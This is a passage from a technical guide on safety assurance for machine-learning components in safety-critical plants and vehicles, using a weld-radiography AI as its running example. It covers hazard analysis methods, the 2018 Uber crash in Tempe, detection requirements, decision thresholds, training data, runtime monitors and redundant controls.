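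Sulaman, of Lund University, and co-authors applied FMEA and STPA to the same forward collision avoidance system for cars and also got similar results. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* reports that its extended version of STPA revealed hazards that ordinary STPA missed, but took more time and was more complex. This is unsurprising because the extended version covers more of the system, as the paper acknowledges.

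This evidence is too weak to justify relying on one method. A dutyholder for the weld AI could sensibly use FMEA for the scanner and database, HAZOP for the path of each film and its result, and STPA for the people who supervise the system. An assessor would probably learn more by asking who took part in the analysis and what information they had than by asking which method they chose.

### Hazards with nothing broken

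Leveson and Thomas describe accidents and incidents in which every component did what its designers intended. In one, ferries in Washington State stopped because the rental cars on board would not start. The rental company had fitted an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off, and nobody had considered cars being carried on a ferry. NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in a similar way. Sensors on its legs produced false signals as the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but the software requirements did not mention it, and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

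The car industry has a standard for such problems, ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It complements the older ISO 26262, which covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics. Under ISO 21448, engineers look for "functional insufficiencies", which may be gaps in the specification or limits in what the system can do. They also look for the "triggering conditions" that turn an insufficiency into hazardous behaviour. For example, a camera that copes badly with glare has an insufficiency, and low sun straight ahead is a triggering condition, so the camera may work well for months if the car is only driven at midday.

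In the weld example, X-rays show a thin gap in the metal clearly when the beam runs along the gap, but only faintly when the beam crosses it at an angle. If the AI is poor at detecting faint lines, a gap at an angle to the beam in a thick weld is a triggering condition. Knowing this is more useful than knowing that the AI misses 2 defects in 20, because the dutyholder can look for welds where the condition is likely and take a second film from another angle.

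ISO 21448 also sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. The aim is to make the known hazardous scenarios safe and to find as many of the unknown ones as possible. Engineers can derive many triggering conditions for a conventional sensor from physics, and they can do the same for the X-ray beam. But the model may also respond badly to a pattern that means nothing to a person, and engineers have to find that kind of condition by experiment.

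### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the software did. The system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 110 metres away, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

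| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
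| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software used an object's previous positions and a goal assigned to its class to predict where it would go. For instance, it normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the previous positions. It therefore kept treating the woman as a new object and could not take into account her steady movement towards the car's lane.

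Uber had also not provided for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, so the software assigned them no goal of crossing the road. NTSB explains that the software might still have predicted such a crossing from a person's movement if it had consistently classified the person as a pedestrian. The missing goal and the discarded positions therefore made each other worse.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had designed it to withhold braking for one second because false alarms could cause violent manoeuvres. Uber relied on the human operator to step in, but she had been looking down, towards where she had put her phone, until about a second before the impact. The NTSB gave her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors.

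People at Uber knew about the hazard of pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, but the design did not take account of it. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators said they occasionally met such pedestrians, and Uber's training prepared operators for them. An FMEA would have been little help, since nothing had failed. A HAZOP team applying the guide word "other than" to the classification might have asked what would happen if the classification changed, and an STPA team would probably have listed "does not brake when a person is in the lane". This is easy to say in hindsight, and either team would still have needed someone who knew what operators met on the road.

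Uber had also created a hazard by switching off a control, the Volvo's own emergency braking, during automated driving. It did so because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's braking active and changed its own software to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere and to keep an object's previous positions when reclassifying it.

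### Whether the list is complete

Nobody can prove that a list of hazards is complete. Hawkins and colleagues accept that analysts cannot even list every scenario in detail for an open environment such as a city street. A dutyholder can instead offer evidence that the search was thorough and that new hazards are now rarely found.

Analysts can show thoroughness by working through every combination of a few important states. For each decision that a system makes, Hawkins and colleagues compare what is really there, what the system has registered and what it then does. For example, a weld may be defective or sound, the AI may report a defect or not, and staff may release the weld or hold it, which gives eight combinations. Without the full list, analysts might overlook the case in which staff hold a sound weld after a false alarm, which could lead to an unnecessary repair that introduces a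 real defect. The list is complete only for the states that analysts include, so it would not cover a film showing the wrong weld if nobody had thought of that possibility.

Hawkins and colleagues also recommend an independent review by an experienced person or further analysis, such as simulation, and suggest checking the scenarios against records from systems in operation. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) suggests comparing the causes analysts predicted with the hazards people reported during the system's life. This comparison is probably the fairest test of a method, but the results arrive too late for the first safety case.

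Records of past events can also give a number. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, uses the types of event that have occurred exactly once. As *Cardinality Estimation Meets Good-Turing* (2015) sets out, the estimated probability that the next event will be of a new type is

number of types seen once ÷ total number of events.

Suppose radiographers have recorded 600 unusual events with the weld system and sorted them into types, and 12 of the types have occurred only once. We can then estimate that about 12/600, or 2%, of further events will be of a type not yet on the list. This works because if we set aside each of the 600 events in turn, its type would be missing from the other 599 in exactly 12 cases. The estimate is uncertain, since chance could easily have produced 8 or 16 single-occurrence types, which would give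 1.3% or 2.7%.

The estimate assumes that the events are independent and that future events come from the same conditions as past ones. If a dirty scanner produced 100 of the 600 events in one week, those 100 would count as little more than one observation, and the estimate should be nearer 12/500, or 2.4%. *Forking* (2026), a study of language models, tested the estimate on text, where words are not independent, and found that it was 86% to 94% of the measured rate of new word sequences. An error of that size would matter little here, but a new welding method could make the old records almost irrelevant.

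The result also depends on how finely people divide events into types. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) sorted recordings from sensors worn during everyday activities into 14 types by activity, then into 78 types by also using the angle of the sensor and the intensity of movement. The finer division left a larger share of situations with too few examples, even though the recordings were the same. Likewise, a dutyholder could merge all the weld events into "bad film" and "wrong result" and get an estimate of zero, or describe each event so precisely that every one was new. Assessors should therefore ask whether the dutyholder fixed the types before counting.

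Even a sound estimate doesn't measure severity, because the formula contains only counts. Pal and colleagues handle consequences separately by giving each situation a weight. In their illustration, a fall has a weight of 1.0 and walking has a weight of 0.2. But nobody can choose a weight for a type of event they haven't imagined. The 2% of new events in the weld example might all be smudged labels, or they might include a kind of crack that the AI never detects.

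## Setting requirements and data for the learned component

Once analysts have listed the hazards, engineers have to turn each one into a number that a model can pass or fail in a test. For the weld AI, the hazard is a pipe in service with an unacceptable defect, and the illustrative limit is 1 such weld per 1,000. If 20 of every 1,000 welds are defective, inspection may miss only 1 of the 20:

required detection rate = 1 − (defective welds allowed ÷ defective welds made) = 1 − 1/20 = 95%.

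This requirement applies to the inspection as a whole. A model that finds 90% of defective welds misses 2 per 1,000 welds inspected, so other controls have to find at least half of those to meet the limit.

The required detection rate also depends on how many defective welds the welders make. If they made 10 per 1,000, a detection rate of 90% would be enough, but a bad batch with 40 per 1,000 would need 97.5%. The dutyholder should therefore record the rate of 20 defective welds per 1,000 as an assumption and keep checking it, even though it is a property of the welding and not of the AI.

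A required detection rate means little unless it specifies the defect size. In *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection* (Xia, Meeker and colleagues, 2026), five people looked for 105 simulated weld cracks on radiographs. The resulting estimates imply that people find about half of cracks 33 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) deep and about 90% of cracks 53 microns deep. The requirement "find 90% of cracks" could therefore be easy or impossible to meet, depending on the size of the cracks. A more useful requirement for the weld AI might be "find at least 90% of unfused areas longer than 2 mm, in steel 10 to 40 mm thick, on correctly exposed films".

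### From a safety objective to a single image

Pai (2025) works through this kind of derivation for an aircraft in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. A camera films the ground ahead while the aircraft taxis, a neural network checks each image for No Entry signs, and the system warns the crew if they are approaching one. Pilots normally see the signs themselves, so the safety assessment rates a failure of the warning as minor and allows one per 1,000 flight hours. Pai divides this allowance among the parts of the system and adjusts for the number of signs per flight, which gives the learned component a limit of 2 missed warnings in 10,000 taxi operations.

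The system does not rely on any single image. It collects the results for 12 images and confirms a sign if the network found one in at least 6 of them, so the warning fails when the network misses the sign in 7 or more. If the network misses a fraction p of images, and the misses are independent, then

P(no warning) = Σ C(12, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, for k = 7 to 12,

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. The result reaches 2 in 10,000 when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement slightly lower, at 0.1, for which the formula gives about 1 in 20,000. A network that misses one image in ten could therefore be good enough.

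The formula's weak point is its assumption that the network's errors on successive images are independent. Pai accepts that successive images from one camera are related, but argues that the formula serves only to set the requirement, and that testers must use realistic sequences to check it. That is sound advice for testing, but the requirement itself still has a gap. Suppose glare hides 1 sign in 100 in all 12 images, and the network misses 9% of the images of other signs. It misses just under 10% of images overall and so meets the requirement, yet the crew gets no warning for at least 1 sign in 100, which is 50 times the limit. Pai also keeps a separate requirement on missed signs per taxi operation, which would expose this failure, so developers should not drop it just because the figure for single images is easier to test.

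Where a model produces a measurement, engineers can set a limit on the size of its errors instead of their frequency. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) does this with "perception contracts", which specify the range of answers the model may return for each true state of the system. Engineers then prove that the system stays safe, for example that a car stays in its lane, whichever of those answers it receives. If the weld AI measured pores to within 0.5 mm, a rule to reject anything it measured above 2.5 mm would never pass a pore larger than 3 mm. This would hold even if the errors were related, because the proof already allows for the worst answer every time. Developers would still have to show that the model stays within the range, and for most learned models they can do so only by testing in conditions they have thought of.

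### Why overall accuracy is a poor measure

Overall accuracy counts every error equally. The classifier in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* classified 231 of 246 test films correctly, or 94%. In 9 of its 15 errors it missed a defect in a weld (2 cracks and 7 cases of porosity), in 5 it reported a defect in a sound weld, and in 1 it confused two types of defect. On the paper's cost assumptions, a missed crack costs about £49,000 on average and missed porosity about £10,000, while an unnecessary repair for either costs £1,000 or less. The 2 missed cracks therefore cost more than the 7 cases of missed porosity, and the 5 false alarms cost £3,000 in total.

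The paper combines these figures into a single risk:

risk = Σ P(true state) × P(output, given that state) × cost of that output in that state,

added up over every true state and every output. It uses this formula to compare ways of working. In one, the model reads every film, and a radiographer checks those on which it reports a crack or incomplete penetration (a weld that does not reach through the full thickness). If the three types of defect are equally common, this is cheaper than having people read every film when more than about 84.5% of welds are sound.

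In the weld example, 98% of welds are sound, so the mixed arrangement would be cheaper. But with the same equal mix of defects, the classifier would clear about 6% of the defective welds, or 1.2 per 1,000 welds inspected, which is over the limit. The dutyholder therefore needs the safety limit as a separate requirement, because the cheapest arrangement can fail to meet it. The comparison also assumes that radiographers never make mistakes, which the paper calls unrealistic.

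An average can also hide a dangerous situation. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) breaks down the results of an object detector for cars by weather and light. The detector found 65% of the people in the images overall, and the same share on clear days, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. Those 22 were fewer than one in a thousand of all the people, so missing every one of them would not have visibly changed the average.

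Developers can prevent this by setting a separate requirement for each situation the hazard analysis identified, such as a gap at an angle to the X-ray beam in a thick weld. But the number of examples of each situation quickly becomes small. The driving images contained only one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. Herd and colleagues take this as a sign that little is known about that situation, not as a detection rate of zero, and suggest more testing there.

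### Choosing the decision threshold

An image classifier normally gives each film a score, and developers choose the threshold above which the score counts as a defect. Adelard finds little evidence that such scores match the real chance of being right, so developers can't treat a score of 0.3 as a 30% chance of a defect and have to choose the threshold from measured results. The table gives illustrative averages for 1,000 welds, of which 20 are defective.

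| Threshold | Defects found | Defects missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 | 2 | 20 | 53% |
| 0.3 | 19 | 1 | 59 | 76% |
| 0.1 | 19.6 | 0.4 | 196 | 91% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 finds one more defect and adds 39 false alarms. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* puts the cost of a radiographer reading a film at £350, so the extra readings cost about £14,000, far less than a missed crack. Lowering the threshold further to 0.1 costs another £48,000 and finds 0.6 more defects, worth about £29,000 if they are cracks. This cost exceeds the benefit, but not grossly, so the ALARP test might still require the lower threshold.

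This calculation assumes that radiographers read the two-hundredth flagged film as carefully as the first. If nine in ten flagged films show sound welds, they may begin to dismiss real defects. Suppose they dismiss 1% of the real defects when the threshold is 0.5, but 10% when it is 0.1. They would then send 17.8 defective welds for repair at 0.5 and 17.6 at 0.1, so the lower threshold would leave the plant slightly less safe. False alarms also lead people to weaken other controls, as when Uber made its test cars wait a second before braking. Adelard warns that an AI meant to detect plant faults early could lose its benefit if it caused more unnecessary shutdowns.

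Published results can make false alarms look rarer than they would be in a plant. In *Quality Assurance of Weld Seams Using Laser Triangulation Imaging and Deep Neural Networks* (2022), the better version of the system found every defective seam in the test and wrongly rejected about 6% of the good ones, and 94% of its alarms were correct. These percentages imply that half the test seams were defective. If only 2% were defective, the same error rates would produce about 61 false alarms for every 20 real defects, so only one alarm in four would be correct.

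The aircraft system has a second threshold, which requires the network to detect a sign in at least 6 of 12 images before a warning is given. If 5 were enough, the network could miss about 17% of images and still meet the limit on missed warnings. But the lower threshold would make false warnings eight times as common if the network also wrongly detected a sign in 10% of the images that had none, again assuming independent errors. Pai leaves false alarms for later work and acknowledges that the present requirements are too optimistic because they omit them.

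ONR calls the balance between the two kinds of error the "operating point" and wants developers to consider it when they write the requirements. The nuclear weld project has so far used only images of defects, so its developers need films of sound welds before they can choose a threshold.

### Writing requirements for the data

The training data largely determine what the model does, so they need written requirements and checks, as any specification would. AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building safety cases for learned components, groups data requirements under the four headings in this table. The examples are illustrative.

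| Property | Requirement for the weld films | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Same steels, thicknesses, X-ray settings and scanner as the plant | Compare the record for each film with the plant's own records |
| Completeness | At least 50 films of each defect type in each thickness band | Count the films in every combination and list the gaps |
| Balance | Defects in half of the training films, and in 2% of the films used to set the threshold | Compare the proportions with production records |
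| Accuracy | At least 99% of labels match the actual weld | Examine a random sample of welds by another method |

The hazard analysis should determine which combinations of conditions to count. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, give an example for a car that parks itself. They start with the danger of hitting a pedestrian, use a fault tree to trace the possible causes, and turn those causes into measurable conditions. Fog, for instance, has five visibility bands, from more than 1,610 metres to less than 60. The car uses these conditions to estimate how far to trust its object detector, but developers could also use them as a checklist for their data. Five levels of daylight, three of rain and five of fog make 75 combinations, and counting the images for each would show developers if they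 had none of, for example, heavy rain at twilight.

Balancing the training data involves a compromise. If the films contain defects in their natural proportion, 10,000 films will include only about 200 defects, and perhaps 4 of the rare kind that matters most. Adelard suggests adding examples of cases where a failure would be especially hazardous. But a model trained on films of which half show defects will tend to report too many, so developers should set the threshold using films with the natural mix.

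Labels can be wrong even when every radiographer agrees. Xia and colleagues point out that a very narrow crack only a few degrees out of line with the X-ray beam may not show on the film. A radiographer who works only from the film will label such a weld as sound, and the model's answer will be counted as correct if it does the same. If 1 of the 20 defects leaves no visible mark, a model that agrees with every label will miss it, which uses up the whole allowance for missed defects. Developers therefore need to check at least a sample of welds in another way, such as with ultrasound or by cutting them open.

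### When experts disagree

Some disagreements come from the way people view the films. In the study by Xia and colleagues, the weakest of the five inspectors, two of whom were inexperienced, could see cracks only if they were about 6 microns deeper than those another inspector could see. The inspectors also missed far more cracks when they could choose their own display settings, so Xia and colleagues fixed the settings and repeated the viewing. Developers who pay radiographers to label films should also fix the display settings.

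Other disagreements are about the rules. Two radiographers may both see a 4 mm pore but disagree about whether it is acceptable. If they record the type and size of each defect separately from the verdict, the project can decide once which defects are acceptable, by reference to the welding standard.

For films that remain in dispute, developers often take a vote, as in the study of weld seams. Suppose three radiographers each independently miss 20% of defects. A majority vote would miss about 10%, so a model that always matched the vote would score 100% against those labels and still miss one defect in ten. Counting a weld as defective if any of the three reports a defect would reduce the misses to 0.8%. But if each also wrongly reports defects in 5% of sound welds, this rule would flag 14% of the sound ones. The rule is probably better for choosing which welds to examine by another method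 than for labelling films.

Both figures for missed defects are optimistic, because a faint crack is hard for everyone to detect. *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning* (2019) compared people with a neural network and found that the same crack was difficult for both. This shared difficulty is also a good reason to keep disputed films. Suppose a model finds 88 of the 90 defects that experts agree on, but only 4 of the 10 that they dispute. Without the disputed films it scores 98% and seems to meet a 95% requirement, but its score on all 100 defects is 92%.

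Sometimes nothing more reliable than expert labels is available. *Multi defect detection and analysis of electron microscopy images with deep learning* (2021) describes metal defects with irregular outlines that both people and software found hard to mark. When labels are this uncertain, a small difference between two models' scores may mean nothing, so developers should report both the scores and how often the experts disagreed.

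### What synthetic data can supply

Good manufacturers produce few defects, so developers have few examples for training the learned component. ONR advises developers to decide at the outset whether data from other applications or synthetic data would be appropriate. Synthetic images come mainly from physics-based simulators or from generative AI trained on a small set of real defects.

Simulation helps with labelling because the developers know exactly where they put each crack and how deep it is. It is also much cheaper than making real specimens. Xia and colleagues placed their 105 simulated cracks at random positions in a weld of varying thickness, which they say would be enormously expensive with real metal.

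The simulator has to model the physics accurately, though. In a comparison using aluminium, the simulator agreed with measurements to within about 2%. In thick steel, scattered X-rays can make up around half of what reaches the detector, which reduces the contrast of a crack. A simulator that left out scattering would make faint cracks too easy to see, so a dutyholder with steel pipes should ask for a comparison in steel. The simulated cracks were also simple notches, whereas real cracks are often irregular.

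Synthetic images are most useful for training when combined with some real ones. In *Curating Synthetic Data for Task-Specific Visual Perception* (2026), detectors trained on very few real images performed badly, but adding simulated images prevented this. Detectors trained on half of the real images plus simulated ones did better than those trained on all of the real images alone. Kühn and Pommeranz (2026), in *SynSur*, used generative AI to create images of surface defects, such as pitting on machine parts. Adding these to a small set of real images closed much of the performance gap to a full set, but synthetic images alone could not replace real data.

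Generated defects can look convincing and still be wrong. *Curating Synthetic Data for Task-Specific Visual Perception* reports that changing only the text prompts produced plausible defects that did not fit the material, and that the unfiltered images contained far too many very small defects. *XCT-SAM* (2026) found that real X-ray scans of metal parts differed markedly from the synthetic scans used for training, and attributed this to differences in how the scans were made and labelled. Engineers who know the parts should inspect a sample of the images and compare the sizes and types of defect with production records.

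Developers are less likely to misjudge the model if they evaluate it only on real images. *The effects of using created synthetic images in computer vision training* (2025), which includes a weld inspection task, used up to 1,200 synthetic images for training but kept 400 real ones for tuning and another 400 for the final test. Simulated films can still help testers explore particular weaknesses, such as the angle at which the model stops detecting a crack.

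A simulator cannot show how often a defect occurs in a particular plant, because its users choose the proportion of simulated welds that have each defect. It also cannot produce a type of defect that nobody has thought to include. The figure of 20 defective welds per 1,000, on which the 95% requirement depends, has to come from real welds.

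## Choosing controls and showing that they work

A model that meets its requirements will still make mistakes, and developers cannot say in advance which inputs will cause them. The dutyholder therefore has to decide what will protect people when the model is wrong. Adelard sets out three claims that a dutyholder can make in a safety case: that the model's failures cause no hazard, that something else in the system prevents the hazard, or that the remaining risk is justified because the model removes greater risks.

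A dutyholder can use different claims for different failures of the same model, for example, one for the weld AI's false alarms and another for its missed detections.

### Failures that cause no hazard

Engineers can make a model's mistakes harmless by limiting its outputs to values that are all safe. Suppose a learned controller adjusts the flow of cooling water to save energy, and a mechanical stop prevents the valve from reducing the flow below 40 litres per minute. If engineers can show that the plant stays cool at any flow the valve allows, a bad choice by the controller may waste energy but does no harm, even if nobody detects it.

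Software can also set the limit, by replacing any value below 40 with 40. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2021), a white paper on robots in hazardous environments, recommends that a learned classifier never control machinery directly, and that a "governor" that engineers can analyse more easily check the classifier's output first. A software limit is easier to adjust than a mechanical stop but also easier to change by mistake, and the dutyholder has to justify it like any other safety software.

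The evidence for this claim is a complete list of the possible outputs and a demonstration that all of them are safe. This is manageable for one valve, but ten valves with five positions each have nearly ten million combinations, and some may be dangerous even though every valve is within its own limits. Engineers may also need to limit how fast the output can change. Adelard notes that learned components can be unusually sensitive to noise in their inputs, which may make their outputs oscillate. A valve that keeps opening and closing within its permitted range could crack a pipe by repeatedly heating and cooling it.

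The claim can also fail because people act on a program's output. A program that summarises maintenance logs may have no connection to the plant's controls, but an engineer who reads a wrong summary might leave a faulty pump in service.

Even when the claim holds, it shows only that the model is harmless. Adelard points out that a random number generator could pass the same test, so the dutyholder still has to show that the model does the job better than a conventional controller. The claim is no use for missed defects, because the weld AI has only two outputs and "cleared" is dangerous whenever the weld is defective.

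### Monitors

If a wrong output could cause harm, engineers can add a monitor, which is a separate device or program that detects a problem and brings the system to a safe state. Adelard distinguishes monitors of the environment, of the model's internal state (its "health") and of its outputs.

An environment monitor checks whether the system is within its operating conditions. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) builds one for a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The monitor checks that the aircraft is within a defined approach corridor, for example no more than three nautical miles from the runway and tilted no more than 10 degrees to either side. In service, satellite navigation and motion sensors could supply these measurements. The rules are simple enough for engineers to verify,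 and they do not depend on the model.

The rules, however, cover only what the sensors measure. When Dario and colleagues added fog and blur to the test images, the recorded positions stayed the same, so the rules could not detect the change. A further monitor therefore measures four properties of each image, including brightness and the amount of visible edges, and rejects images with values that are extreme compared with the training images. It takes its limits from the model's training data, so a gap or mistake in that data affects both the monitor and the model. Such flaws can easily occur. Only 64% of the images in the original training set were inside the approach corridor, and Dario and colleagues removed the rest before training.

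An unfamiliar image is also only a rough sign of an error. The model may handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on an ordinary one, such as a correctly exposed film of a thick weld with a very faint gap. Adelard advises against relying heavily on the detection of unfamiliar inputs. It may be better to control the environment, for instance by installing lights so that a camera never operates in the dark.

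A health monitor checks for signs of trouble inside the model. The simplest uses the model's confidence score. Dario and colleagues instead recorded the internal values that accompanied correct detections in training, and rejected any new detection with values outside those ranges. This approach can fail when the model misses an object, because if the model has not registered a crack, its internal values may look the same as for a sound weld.

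Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, measured this weakness with a model that detects people in photographs. On its own, the model found 64.3% of the people. They then added monitors that rejected suspicious images, with thresholds set to allow 5% false alarms. Three monitors that used only the model's internal values raised the share of people found in the accepted images to between 65.1% and 65.5%, a gain of little practical value. A monitor that also used a second, general-purpose image model raised it to 84.5%.

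The second model probably supplied information that the detector lacked, but the comparison is not entirely fair because Zimmermann and colleagues trained the better monitor on examples of the detector's failures and the three simpler ones only on its successes. The better monitor also gained much less on images with rain, snow or fog, where the share rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. Even in the best result, the detector missed nearly one person in six in the images the monitor accepted.

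A behaviour monitor checks the outputs. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of an unmanned aircraft that an AI flies within a permitted block of airspace. A conventional navigation system detects when the aircraft leaves the block, and a conventional guidance system then takes over. Neither uses AI, so engineers can justify both in the usual way.

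In a self-driving car, a similar monitor might check each planned manoeuvre for collisions. But if the monitor and the planner get their list of nearby objects from the same learned software, both will miss any pedestrian that the software misses. A monitor can also look for inconsistent outputs, such as an object whose label keeps changing. Such a check might have raised an alarm in the Uber car in Tempe, which kept reclassifying the woman in the road, although Uber would still have had to decide how the car should respond.

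*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends monitoring all of these together, along with data flow and whether the model responds in time. For the weld AI, that would catch poor films and software faults but not many missed defects, because "cleared" is a plausible result for almost any film.

### A simple controller that takes over

A monitor needs something safe to switch to. In runtime assurance, this is a simple controller that engineers have verified, which takes over from a complex one that they cannot verify. Engineers originally proposed Simplex, the best-known design, for trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: the complex controller, the simple controller, and a monitor that selects which one is in charge. Engineers have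 to design the switching rule separately for each use.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the simple controller only has to keep the system safe or bring it back to safety. It does not have to do the same job as the learned controller. If a learned controller steers a trolley of waste drums through a busy store, the simple controller might only brake.

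The monitor has to switch early enough for braking to prevent a collision. Suppose the trolley moves at 2 metres per second, takes half a second to react and slows by 1 metre per second every second. It travels 1 metre before the brakes act and 2 metres while braking (2² ÷ (2 × 1)), so the monitor has to switch by the time an obstacle is 3 metres away. If a wet floor halves the deceleration, the monitor has to switch at 5 metres. Engineers could use 5 metres all the time, but the trolley would then often brake needlessly on a dry floor.

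*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reduces this drawback for mobile robots. During operation, the system calculates the region from which a simple controller can still recover in the current context, and it can choose between several such controllers. It stayed safe when the researchers deliberately introduced faults, and it protected a robot whose main controller had learned by imitating examples.

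To use this arrangement in a safety case, the dutyholder needs evidence for the simple controller, the switching rule and the measurements that the rule depends on. The measurements are often the weak point. If the trolley relies on a learned detector to recognise people, it will not brake for a person the detector misses. A laser scanner that measures the distance to any solid object avoids this problem because it doesn't have to recognise the object.

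Some systems also have no action that is always safe. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-driving taxi that dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. Its software misclassified the situation and pulled the car over when it should have stayed still. Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, but here the software chose its fallback using the same faulty perception that the rest of the system relied on.

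Bloomfield and Rushby describe nuclear plants as having a control system that runs the plant, a limitation system that intervenes to keep it within a safe range, and a shutdown system that stops it if the others fail. The dutyholder's strongest safety claim depends on the shutdown system. The limitation system reduces the number of shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest the same layers for systems with AI, where a learned component could run the plant or vehicle without the main safety claim depending on it.

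### Whether two controls fail together

For the weld AI, holding the weld is an easy safe state, but the dutyholder needs another inspection to know when to hold it. Suppose ultrasound finds 90% of defects, and the dutyholder uses it on every weld the AI clears and also has people re-read 10% of the cleared films. The table shows how many defective welds would enter service for every 1,000 made, against a limit of 1.

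| Controls after the AI | Defective welds entering service |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Re-reading | 1.84 |
| Re-reading and ultrasound, with independent errors | 0.18 |
| The same, but ultrasound cannot detect 20% of the remaining defects | 0.52 |
| The same, but ultrasound cannot detect 50% of them | 1.01 |

Re-reading alone could meet the limit only if people re-read 62.5% of the cleared films, or about 600 films per 1,000 welds. Ultrasound easily meets it if its errors are independent of the AI's, because it then misses only 10% of the remaining 1.84 defects. If 20% of those defects are invisible to both methods, it misses all of these and 10% of the others:

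1.84 × (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.52.

This is almost three times as many as with independent errors, but an ordinary test of the ultrasound would barely show the difference. The AI finds most defects, so the few that are invisible to both would reduce the ultrasound's overall detection rate only from 90% to about 88%. The dutyholder has to test the ultrasound on defects that the AI misses, and check the 80% detection rate for people who re-read films in the same way.

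Suppose the dutyholder collects 20 defects that the AI and the re-reading have missed, and ultrasound finds 15 of them. This suggests that about 0.46 defective welds per 1,000 would enter service. With so few examples, the true detection rate could be as low as 54% at 95% confidence, but even then about 0.84 per 1,000 would enter service, which is within the limit. Collecting the 20 defects is the hard part because it would take more than 10,000 welds. Engineers can instead make specimens with the kinds of defects the AI misses, but they have to show that the specimens are realistic.

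Bloomfield and Rushby say there is no feasible way to validate that two systems fail independently, because some situations are difficult for any system and testers may never have thought of them. But they accept that modest confidence in independence is feasible. That is enough for the welds, which stay within the limit as long as fewer than about half of the remaining defects are invisible to ultrasound.

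It also helps to have a physical reason to expect the two methods to miss different things. For example, a thin gap at an angle to the X-ray beam may barely show on film, but its flat face can reflect ultrasound strongly. There is no such reason to expect a second neural network trained on the same films to miss different things from the first. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that duplicate learned components can share design faults, and favours different algorithms or types of sensor. Adelard adds that retraining a model with the same examples in a different order does not address mistakes in the training data.

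Two methods can also fail together for reasons unrelated to detecting defects. If a clerk swaps the numbers of two welds before inspection, both the X-ray and the ultrasound results will go into the wrong records. Analysts should look for such causes in the hazard analysis before multiplying the failure rates.

### People as a control

When a monitor detects a problem, Adelard expects the system to hand over to a person in most cases, because a conventional system usually cannot do the AI's work. But people are a useful control only if they can do what the safety case assumes. ONR's *Human Reliability Analysis* (2022), a guide for its inspectors, accepts an operator's action as part of a safety measure only if the operator has enough time, adequate information to diagnose the fault and suitable training. Existing plants also need written procedures that people follow.

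In the worst fault, the heated tank warms from 110 °C to 120 °C in ten seconds, so an operator could not replace the automatic trip. If a slower fault warmed it by 1 °C per minute, the operator would have ten minutes. Noticing the alarm might take two minutes, finding the cause four and reaching the switch three, which leaves one to spare. ONR has more confidence in times measured on the real plant than in estimates from drawings. It also warns against assuming that people become more reliable with more time, unless something new happens in that time, such as another alarm or a change of shift.

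The person also has to be able to recognise a wrong answer. Adelard says that operators need, in a sense, to be able to do the task themselves, which could be a problem if the dutyholder is buying the AI in order to employ less experienced staff. An explanation from the AI cannot replace this ability, because current methods do not reliably show why a model gave its answer.

Even an expert may struggle to spot errors that are rare. If the weld AI clears 962 of 1,000 welds and 2 of those are defective, a radiographer who re-reads 50 cleared films a day will see a missed defect about once every two working weeks. A dutyholder could slip in films with known defects to measure how many the radiographer finds, but too many would make the task more interesting than it is in normal work.

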